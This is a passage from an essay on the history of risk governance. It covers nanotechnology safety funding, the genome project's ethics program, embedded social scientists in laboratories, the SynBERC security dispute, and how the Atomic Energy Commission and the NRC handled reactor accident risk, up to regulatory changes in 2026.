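| 2011, requested | $116.9 million | 6.6% |
| 2024, "responsible development" | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated, "responsible development" | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
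| 2026, requested, "responsible development" | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The last three rows use a newer category that is, if anything, broader than the old one, so the fall in EHS research may be larger than it looks.

The research also produced practical results. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limiting workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes to one microgram per cubic meter of air, averaged over a working day. The limit is advisory, but employers can measure their air against it. This is good evidence that EHS research was more than a way to reassure nervous members of the public.

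Engineered nanomaterials have caused no large disaster, but this is weak evidence that the NNI managed the risk well. Most of the materials may be harmless in the amounts people are exposed to. Research and publicity may have made manufacturers more careful. Or some harm may be slow to appear, as it was with asbestos, whose diseases usually take decades to develop. The record so far is not enough to tell these explanations apart, or to tell whether $30 million a year would have done as well as $90 million.

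The NNI's own officials played down even this smaller danger. In 2010, after a news series accused the government of neglecting it, the coordination office replied that the "essentially theoretical risk" identified so far should be balanced against new products, growth and jobs. Bosso recognized the argument from 1947, when supporters of synthetic pesticides had used it. The harm from those chemicals took decades to detect. Officials were now calling toxicity theoretical, although it had displaced replicators as a concern partly because it could be measured.

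The lack of a disaster is also not evidence about the catastrophic risk that toxicity replaced as a concern, because a machine that nobody has built cannot have caused an accident, however dangerous it would be.

### The NNI in 2026

Total NNI spending fell from a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010 to an estimated $1.5 billion in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. It then recovered to $2.25 billion in 2024, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* called the 2025 request of $2.2 billion an all-time record. But risk research did not recover with it. In 2024 the agencies spent less than half as much on responsible development as the Council's 2012 committee had recommended for EHS research alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

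Under the budget requests that the National Science and Technology Council published in April 2026, the National Institutes of Health would spend $8.2 million on responsible development, down from $19.1 million in 2024, and the National Science Foundation $3.2 million, down from $13.5 million. The only other agencies with money in the category would be the Environmental Protection Agency, with $2.8 million, and the Food and Drug Administration, with $1.3 million. The occupational safety institute, which proposed the nanotube limit, would have none, though the President's advisers had once put hazards to workers first. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, would increase its total nanotechnology spending to $394 million. Congress may have provided more than these requests.

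Around 2010 the President's advisers welcomed plans to give the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Food and Drug Administration their first dedicated money for nanotechnology, and hoped the funding would last. The Commission spent about $50,000 on nanotechnology in 2024 and nothing in 2025.

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office and the working group on environmental and health implications still exist. According to a 2020 description, the office's director is on loan from a federal agency and reports to a White House official. The office now also provides staff for the group that coordinates federal research on microelectronics, one of the administration's priorities.

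Outside reviews of the NNI once examined its handling of risk but have since turned to other matters. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) aimed to improve the NNI's value for "economic prosperity and national security". The committee made six recommendations, none of them about risk. They covered subjects such as a public map of research facilities, travel money for the people who use them, and investment in new equipment. One was that Congress renew the program as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

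Even these reviews may not continue. In 2023 the President's science advisers proposed changes to the 2003 Act, including ending the mandatory reviews and the annual budget supplement (Executive Gov, 2023). The government publishes its yearly figures for risk research in that supplement, so without it outsiders would have no regular official count to check.

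## What ethics researchers inside the programs could and could not change

Toxicologists who studied nanomaterials could give employers a limit on carbon nanotubes in workplace air. Philosophers and social scientists inside promotion programs had nothing so definite to offer, and most of them had much less money. The Human Genome Project was the exception in funding. When a House committee refused in 2003 to reserve 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget for societal research, the genome project had been setting aside that share of its own budget for about twelve years.

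### The genome project's 5 percent

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first head of the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In October 1988, answering a reporter at a press conference, he announced that 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget would pay for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). Eric Juengst, the first chief of the program Watson had promised, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the congressional subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised as the scientists. In 1990 Juengst heard a senior NIH official ask Watson why he wanted to spend money "subsidizing the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'".

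The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, agreed to spend 3 percent of its own genome money on ethics research after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome center, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, to set aside at least 5 percent of its funding for outside researchers. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside at $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and $23.53 million in 2023. This was a lot of money for ethicists but very little next to the funding for the science. By 1993 the program had paid out just over $10 million in all. Juengst pointed out that a single genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that much that year.

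Most of the money went to scholars who proposed their own projects to panels of their peers. They could publish whatever they concluded, but a grant gave them no power to stop or delay anyone's experiment.

Their clearest early success concerned genetic testing by employers. The program's advisers asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the new Americans with Disabilities Act would prevent companies from screening job applicants' genes. The Commission first replied that the Act covered only tests that diagnose an existing condition. After three years of argument among the Commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, the Commission agreed that the Act covered all genetic testing before employment.

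Other results took longer and involved more people. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. NHGRI claims only that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to the law, which seems right, since patient groups had lobbied for such a law for years. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) says that ELSI findings went into a federal advisory committee's report that became part of the evidence in that case. Two of the three work at a center that NHGRI funds, so they have some interest in the program's reputation.

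Ethics researchers inside the genome project got its scientists to recruit more DNA donors, which took the scientists extra time. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from one person. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who both directed the project's ELSI program, recall in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the scientists were not much worried, because the sample carried no name. ELSI researchers replied that somebody might identify the donor later, and that the sequence would also reveal things about the donor's relatives. The project then recruited more donors under a new consent procedure. Boyer and McEwen call this the program's first direct contribution to the scientists' daily work. The ethics researchers succeeded only in part, because about 70 percent of the finished reference sequence still came from one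 man.

The program had more influence on the HapMap Project, which began soon after 2001 and mapped common differences in DNA among people from several parts of the world. ELSI researchers insisted that the organizers consult each community before collecting samples from its members. They also helped write rules for naming the groups, so that readers would be less likely to confuse ancestry with race. The consultations slowed the project and frustrated some of the scientists, but they also helped protect it from the accusations of "biopiracy" that an earlier, similar study had faced.

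### Whom the ethicists answered to

In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the ELSI programs had no effective way to present policy recommendations to Congress or the president, and called for a separate advisory commission. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant writing for the Institute of Medicine, thought the program's basic flaw was that it had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear route for passing on what it learned.

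Her main example was the test that shows whether a healthy person carries a gene for cystic fibrosis. In late 1991 the program gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to study how doctors should offer the test. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a report on it in August 1992, before the studies had produced results. By early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate, and much of the argument had died down. The studies were still useful to doctors. Boyer and McEwen trace a 1997 NIH conference on the test, and the clinical guidelines that followed it, to this work.

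Juengst found the complaint about the program's routes to policymakers "quite mysterious". The program had reached the White House through a task force report and the employment commission through a letter, and he thought this was as good as anyone else managed in Washington. He was right that it had found routes, but each depended on another body with power being willing to listen. He also conceded that all four of the program's policy priorities lay "downstream" of the genome project, in what clinics, employers and insurers would do with its results.

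The genome center's director could dismiss at will the advisers who set those priorities, the ELSI Working Group. Lori Andrews, a law professor, became the group's chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as director, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned that February, complaining that the center interfered with the group's budget and its public positions. Collins denied that he had kept the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

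Less than three months later, Collins and an Energy Department official appointed a committee to evaluate the group. The committee found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended that policy questions go to a new advisory committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as routine planning. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether it was a way to get rid of an inconvenient group.

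Whatever the motive, ethics advice was partly separated from the genome institute. In 1998 the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing, and the advisers who remained inside the institute mostly reviewed its ELSI grants and suggested priorities.

The grant program has survived because the law protects its money, though not its staff. In NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the current advisers count more than 600 projects over 35 years. They also report that the institute has lost its communications office, cannot update its website and does not know whether it will keep the site. They thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that the grants were still available.

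### How much of this concerned catastrophe

From the start, the genome project's ethics researchers could not take up the question of whether the project deserved its funding. Juengst openly admitted this. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, found it unremarkable because nobody should expect a project to fund an objective assessment of its own importance.

Catastrophic harm was almost as absent. The program has published several lists of subjects it wanted scholars to study, which are easier to count than 600 grants. The latest is in NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), and Dolan and colleagues reprint the earlier ones.

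| List | Subjects | On catastrophic harm | Nearest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals, 1990 | 9 | 0 | Past misuse of genetics, especially eugenics |
| Policy priorities, 1991 | 4 | 0 | Changing ideas of "normalcy" and "humanness" |
| Goals for 1998–2003 | 5 | 0 | How race and ethnicity affect the use of genetic information |
| Grant renewal, 2026 | 4 | 0 | Norms, values and beliefs about genomics |

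Eugenics might deserve to count because it did harm on a vast scale. It led American states to sterilize people by force and helped inspire the Holocaust. If it counts, the total is one subject in 22.

This omission is easier to defend than the NNI's. Drexler had described a specific way in which nanotechnology might destroy the biosphere, and nobody had made a comparable argument about reading the human genome. Scholars could also propose topics that were not on the list. Some early grantees wrote about altering the genes that children inherit, which struck critics as fanciful. Boyer and McEwen report that this work now informs debates about gene editing, so at least some speculative ethics has proved useful.

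### A social scientist in the laboratory

Langdon Winner warned Congress in 2003 against copying ELSI for nanotechnology, and Congress did not provide a comparable budget. In 2005 the National Science Foundation created two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, one at Arizona State University and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It committed about $6 million to the first and $5 million to the second for five years, renewed both grants once, and let them end around 2016. Together the centers initially cost a little over $2 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of what the agencies were then spending on nanotechnology. They answered to the Foundation as grantees and had no say in which nanotechnology projects it funded.

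The Santa Barbara center studied the history of the field, its global industry and how people perceive its risks. The Arizona center, under the political scientist David Guston, developed anticipatory governance, an idea meant to address a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to steer it, and by the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on it.

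Guston and his colleagues proposed that a society prepare to steer technology early, without claiming to predict its course. Researchers would work out several plausible futures, ask members of the public what they thought of them, and put social scientists in contact with laboratories while the research could still change. This approach could include catastrophic futures, but the center's best-known public exercise, the citizens' panels of 2008, dealt with human enhancement.

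Erik Fisher, who joined the Arizona center, had already developed a method for the laboratory part. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham compare research to a river. Upstream, officials decide which projects to fund, and downstream, regulators decide which products people may sell. In between, scientists make hundreds of small choices about materials and methods that few people outside the laboratory look at. "Modulation" means adjusting these choices during the research in light of their effects on society.

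Fisher's 2006 poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, lists the steps of the method. The visitor and the researcher pick an upcoming decision, list the alternatives, identify what is influencing the choice, and write down the decision and the reason for it. They return to these steps as the work changes. An engineer who has always used a certain solvent might notice for the first time that it was a choice, and that a less toxic solvent would work.

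*Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory*, by Fisher and Mahajan, describes the first full test, in which an "embedded humanist" worked with three graduate engineers for twelve weeks. The humanist tried only to make the engineers aware that they could change their decisions, but one engineer still changed several. Fisher and Mahajan concluded that the conversations added value to the research and did not hamper it.

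Fisher's early observations of graduate researchers in the same university's engineering department help explain why the other two might not have changed anything. The students had considerable freedom in technical decisions. But they found it easy to think of benefits from their work and hard to think of harms, and believed societal concerns were the group leader's job.

The study is good evidence that the method can work but poor evidence of how often it does, because it involved only three engineers, had no comparison group, and was co-written by Mahajan, who was a professor of mechanical engineering there. The kind of decision altered also matters, since changing a waste container and abandoning a dangerous material would both count.

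With another grant from the National Science Foundation, Fisher then tried the method on a larger scale. Ten doctoral students from nine universities each studied two similar laboratories in different places, usually in different countries, according to the project's annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012). The design made it possible to check whether the first result depended on one laboratory or one visitor.

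The most consistent finding was that scientists stopped denying that they made decisions. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, one of the students, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a participant in the same study exclaimed after an exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!" A scientist told another student, Antonio Calleja-López, that there were no politics in the laboratory, then looked again at his own diagram and found politics everywhere in it. One director told a visiting philosopher, half joking, "you make us think about things we are not supposed to think about."

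These are changes in how people talked, reported by observers who wanted the method to succeed. Fisher and Guston also mention effects on the research itself, but their evidence is strongest on what the scientists learned. The laboratories had also agreed to let a questioner in, which the most defensive ones presumably would not have done. Still, the change in talk probably had some value, because people rarely reconsider a choice before they notice they are making one.

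Catastrophic harm got no special attention in this work. Fisher and Mahajan studied how engineers make decisions and deliberately left aside the question of which societal concerns matter most. No step in Fisher's protocol involves assessing how large a harm might be. It is harder to tell how much of the centers' wider output dealt with catastrophic harm, because a study of public attitudes or enhancement may touch on extreme outcomes without being about them.

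The method also has a limit, which Fisher made explicit in the poster. Funders and regulators decide whether a technology goes ahead, and laboratory researchers decide how. The method therefore suits a concern such as toxicity well. It suits a catastrophic concern only when a change in how the research is done would remove the danger, as when a biologist picks a strain that cannot survive outdoors. It does not suit the concern that a technology should not be built at all, because laboratory researchers do not make that decision. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who commented on the method in 2011, thought it promising but saw a need for change in the wider institutions that govern research.

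### Paul Rabinow and SynBERC

The ethics group with the highest formal rank was in synthetic biology, which tries to make engineering living things as predictable as other engineering. In 2006 the National Science Foundation gave $16 million over five years to the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a coalition of laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley. Late that year the coalition made "Human Practices" one of its core research areas, alongside the technical ones. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, led the group with Gaymon Bennett.

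Rabinow and Bennett did not want to run another ELSI program. They chose the name "human practices" to replace "ethical and social consequences", a phrase that implies waiting for the science and then studying its results. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, they argued that collaboration should mean more than "observation and advice" and more than making scientists submit to oversight. They wanted to work with the biologists as equals on shared problems. But the group had no veto, and the biologists ran the center and its laboratories.

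The group named security as one of four subjects for special attention, along with ethics, new forms of organization and industrial relations. Roughly a quarter of its stated agenda therefore bore on catastrophic harm, a larger share than in any of the ELSI lists. Rabinow's public break with the center was over security.

In October 2011, the *New York Times* article *Lab Fight Raises U.S. Security Issues* (Gollan, 2011) reported that Rabinow had resigned the previous summer, complaining that the center was doing too little to prevent a biological disaster. He told Gollan that he had begun to worry about "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are" and that somebody could modify a virus and release it on an airplane or subway. Anthony Stavrianakis, one of his graduate students, who also resigned, said the center's leaders did not take the threat seriously enough. Richard Ebright, a chemist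 at Rutgers University, also worried that engineered organisms might fall into the hands of a terrorist.

The center's leaders published far less about the quarrel than Rabinow's group, which published a book about it, *Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett 2012). Stavrianakis summed up the center's position as "everything is under control". After the quarrel, the center kept a policy program until its federal funding ended in 2016. The program's researchers included Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist who wrote on how governments should regulate gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. The leaders thus seem to have wanted some kind of policy work, though perhaps not Rabinow's.

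Both sides had a point. The danger of a virus on an airplane came from the general spread of biological knowledge, and a group of university laboratories could not have prevented it alone. Gollan called Rabinow a "biosafety expert" in a passage republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, but Rabinow was an anthropologist, and the research center might reasonably have wanted specialists to handle biosafety. But a leading research center teaches its field's methods and sets its habits, so it has some responsibility for what outsiders can do with them. Stavrianakis was also right that the spread of skills meant no one could promise control.

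Stavrianakis was also one of the ten students in Fisher's project. He visited synthetic biology laboratories in the United States and Switzerland for it, and reported that a researcher who had feared talk of "ethics" came to think that ethics and science could "work well together". A scientist thus listened to him about her own work, but he made no progress with a center on its policy.

### Do such researchers lend a program legitimacy?

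Critics have long suspected that programs hire ethicists to look responsible. Boyer and McEwen quote the charge that ELSI researchers risk becoming "handmaidens of the science". The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to apply for ELSI money in 1990 to keep its views independent. Andrews recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

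If Watson made the remark, he may have been joking. Juengst and Hanna describe him urging the advisers to do more, and Hanna says he insisted on including Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist skeptical of the genome project. Watson's motives are not enough evidence for the charge.

Juengst proposed checking whether scholars who took the money criticized the genome project less than those who did not. That would be a fair test of whether the money bought silence, and the individual cases he gives suggest it did not. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist with an ELSI grant, criticized the metaphors that scientists used to promote the project. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, called the split of 95 percent for sequencing and 5 percent for its consequences "particularly absurd". NIH once canceled an ELSI conference grant that reviewers had approved, but it reinstated the grant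 after a national controversy.

The program probably had more effect on which questions scholars asked. Dolan and colleagues point out that NHGRI needs thousands of volunteers for its studies, and patients who will accept genomic medicine, so it may give low priority to research that helps with neither. A review in 2000 found few studies of the broader social effects of genetic knowledge. Juengst wrote that by the mid-1990s his staff had to defend studies of the project's history and assumptions at greater and greater length, even after peer reviewers had approved them. An institution can shape a field this way without censoring anyone. Questions about catastrophic risk are especially easy to leave unfunded because no clinic or patient is waiting for the answers.

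In 1992 Thomas Murray, a member of the ELSI Working Group, warned that the public might overestimate what ELSI could do and "let down its guard". Congress did not let down its guard completely, since the House committee examined the program that same year and found it inadequate. But some observers cited by Hanna admired Watson's timing, because his promise may have headed off regulation. The government did not create a separate advisory committee on genetic testing until 1998, six years after the House committee had asked for a commission.

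Insiders won small but real changes, as defenders say. The genome project got more donors and better consent, the HapMap Project consulted its communities, and an engineer in Colorado changed several decisions. Outsiders also influenced law and policy, although defenders say they win no changes. The Office of Technology Assessment took up cystic fibrosis testing before the ELSI program did, and patient groups lobbied Congress directly. Outsiders seem to have had much less influence on what happens inside a laboratory.

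The changes that insiders won in the genome projects mostly helped the projects too. A scandal over one identifiable donor would have hurt the genome project, and accusations of biopiracy could have ended the HapMap Project. The ethicists could therefore ask for a delay and offer the projects protection in return. Someone who warns of a catastrophe usually has less to offer a program, because the remedy may be to give up the work, and the protection goes mainly to people outside the program. Rabinow's departure fits this explanation, though one quarrel with several possible causes cannot prove it.

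## When the promoter controlled the danger: nuclear reactors and dangerous pathogens

Paul Rabinow could resign from a research center but had no power to stop its experiments. Two American agencies did have such power over technologies they were promoting. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could refuse to license a nuclear reactor, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could refuse to fund an experiment. Officials at both agencies accepted that the worst possible accident would be catastrophic.

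### A license from the agency that wanted the reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors for the first time. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already built the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Companies needed an AEC permit to build a reactor and a license to run it, so the AEC had the authority over safety that the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) would later lack.

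At first the commissioners worried about using that authority too much. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could end nuclear power before it got started. His concern was reasonable, because coal was cheap and companies could decline to build reactors.

The AEC's two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised in a letter that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway and did not publish the letter. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on license applications. Labor unions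 sued to cancel the permit, but the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966. The building contained the accident, as the AEC had predicted, and nobody was injured, but the committee had been right that important things were still unknown.

### The worst case and its odds

In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which would limit what nuclear companies had to pay after an accident, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated this for a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, in the Atomic Energy Commission report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a candid account by the official historian of today's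 nuclear regulator, describes the report's worst case, in which the normal cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Act capped compensation at $560 million, about a twelfth of the property damage.

Few promoters have published such a death estimate for their own technology. The AEC paired it with a reassuring probability for the accident, about one in a million per reactor per year. That probability came from a poll of experts, and the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact value. At that probability, 100 such reactors would kill an average of one person every three years, but at one in 500 they would kill an average of 680 people a year.

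In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so they held more radioactive material, and the estimated consequences of an accident were far worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives estimates of 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

The AEC looked for a better estimate of the probability of an accident to accompany these figures. According to Wellock, a contractor with very little operating data could say only that a reactor should have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method, combining judgment with failure data, gave far smaller odds. Even its most pessimistic estimate implied only about one accident in a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did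 not publish the update.

The AEC had published the 1957 study even though it gave a death toll without a probability. The new estimate had the same defect, which was a real argument for withholding it, since people can learn very little about their risk from a death toll alone. But the main difference between the two was that the new number was worse. The AEC also kept licensing larger reactors while it withheld the estimate of the harm an accident at one of them could cause.

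### What the staff said about emergency cooling

Until 1966, reactor designers relied on the containment building to hold in whatever a damaged reactor released. That year, experts reviewing two large plants realized that a melted core might break through the building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer call widespread damage impossible and instead had to argue that it was very unlikely.

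The AEC chose to base its safety case on emergency cooling systems, which flood an overheating core with water, although nobody had tested them at full scale. It also shifted safety research away from the behavior of melted cores and toward tests of those systems. An industry association thought research on extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The shift was close to substitution, since the AEC studied how to prevent the worst accident and largely stopped studying the accident.

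In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break instead of cooling the core. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972, before a board made up of AEC employees. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and sixty citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall 1974, *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*).

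The most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two members of the regulatory staff, had warned in a 1971 memo that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base plant licensing on it. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues in the field who shared his reservations about the rules. Weinberg wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations not checked against large experiments. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting staff witness.

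Other disagreements stayed private. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing (1972)*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the chairman that its advice should reach the public only in written consensus reports. This can make a committee's advice clearer, but it hides how divided the members were.

The dissenters won some concessions in December 1973, when the AEC issued final rules that lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and tightened the required calculations. Larger experiments, which began in Idaho in 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than assumed in the calculations. But the AEC did not know this when it issued the licenses, as the dissenters had correctly argued.

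Courts were reluctant to overrule the AEC on technical matters. In *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), judges let nine plants keep running while AEC staff studied a newly discovered problem with their fuel. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), an appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or slow twenty plants over emergency cooling. Only the AEC could realistically stop a plant on safety grounds, and its officials had spent years arguing that the plants were safe.

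### How the AEC lost its second job

Opponents had more success with questions about openness and procedure. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to explain why it treated major accidents as too unlikely to analyze. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC released it.

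By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to properly calculate the odds of a serious accident. The commissioners hoped his study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, a commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, resisted any estimate of consequences, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He agreed only after Rasmussen roughly estimated the odds at one in a million.

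Rasmussen's team then worked through how pumps, valves, power supplies and people could fail together. Its August 1974 draft put the chance of an accident far above the figure that had reassured people since 1957. Wellock gives the successive estimates, which did not all count the same kind of accident.

| Estimate | What it counted | Chance per reactor per year | With 100 reactors, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
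| Expert poll, 1957 | Worst-case accident | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| AEC contractor, 1960s | Major accident | At most 1 in 500 | 5 years or more |
| AEC's mixed method, 1960s | Major accident | 1 in 100 million or much less | 1 million years or much longer |
| Rasmussen's rough estimate, 1973 | Core melt with serious health effects | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| Rasmussen's draft, 1974 | Core melt | 1 in 17,000 | 170 years |

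The team expected most core melts to harm few people, and outside reviewers later found serious flaws in its calculations. But the team also found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The AEC had wanted the study for public relations, but its staff got an unwelcome and useful answer, and the agency published it. Rasmussen and Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the work day to day, had the time and the methods to find something they did not expect.

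Congress broke up the AEC that October. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and its research and promotion went to a new energy agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Distrust of the AEC's safety work was one reason for the breakup. Another was that after the 1973 oil embargo, Congress and the White House wanted one agency for all energy research, and a regulator of one energy source did not fit well there.

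### Three Mile Island as a test of separation

The NRC was four years old when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and the small release of radiation caused no detectable deaths. Rasmussen's team had described this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

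President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC's licensing staff asked companies to analyze accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two systems failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. When a safety problem affected many plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. The damaged reactor had run for 13 months with safety questions still open. Inspectors often relied on the companies' own records, and nobody systematically searched past incident reports for patterns.

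Separation gave the authority to the NRC, but at first most of its staff came from the AEC. Some of the faults also had little to do with promotion, since engineers who think mainly about equipment may neglect operator training in any agency.

The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator from outside the NRC and an outside committee to oversee the agency. Carter strengthened the chairman's powers in 1980 but kept the five commissioners. The NRC then required new training, equipment and emergency plans at every plant, and the United States has had no core melt at a commercial plant since. Separating regulation from promotion may have made these requirements easier to impose, because an NRC official could demand an expensive repair without also having to defend reactor sales. But the accident would have pushed any regulator in the same direction, so it is hard to be sure.

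### A regulator told to help

By the 2020s, the common complaint was that the NRC stopped too much. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump's executive order of May 23, says that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, while only two of those the NRC has authorized since have entered commercial operation. The comparison overstates the NRC's role. Orders for reactors collapsed in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing costs rose, and cheap natural gas later made new reactors hard to justify. But the underlying complaint is fair. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for accidents but seldom for the pollution from coal plants that run because nobody built a reactor.

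Congress had already moved in that direction with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes the old statement, under which the NRC regulated to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. The NRC (2025) adopted a new statement that describes its mission as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. When voting on the change, one commissioner noted that the Act did not change the agency's core role.

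Trump's order went further. It says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which is close to the dual mandate of 1954. The NRC does not fund reactors or sell them, so it has not become another AEC, but its officials must now weigh economic and national security benefits when they decide on licenses. The order also:

- gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees it can collect;
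- cuts the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum;
- tells the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department has already addressed in testing a design;
- tells the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk.

The instruction on tested designs partly reverses the 1974 split, because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work. The rule that followed was milder. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants can submit data from those departments' demonstration reactors, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the tested one. The order's claim that the radiation model lacks a sound scientific basis is disputed. A National Research Council committee concluded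 in 2006 that the evidence was consistent with the model.

The NRC has also lost some independence from the White House. A February 2025 order put the rules of independent agencies under White House review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said he had been given no cause.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which plants, hospitals and laboratories had followed for 50 years. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the maximum doses would not change and that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, denied that the agency was lowering its standards. Nieh (2026) refused a senator's request to extend public comment beyond 45 days. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, and asked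 whether anyone had evaluated their combined effect on safety. In November, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC limited the safeguards committee's reviews mainly to new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues. Congress had established that committee in law in 1957 because the AEC had ignored its advice on Fermi 1.

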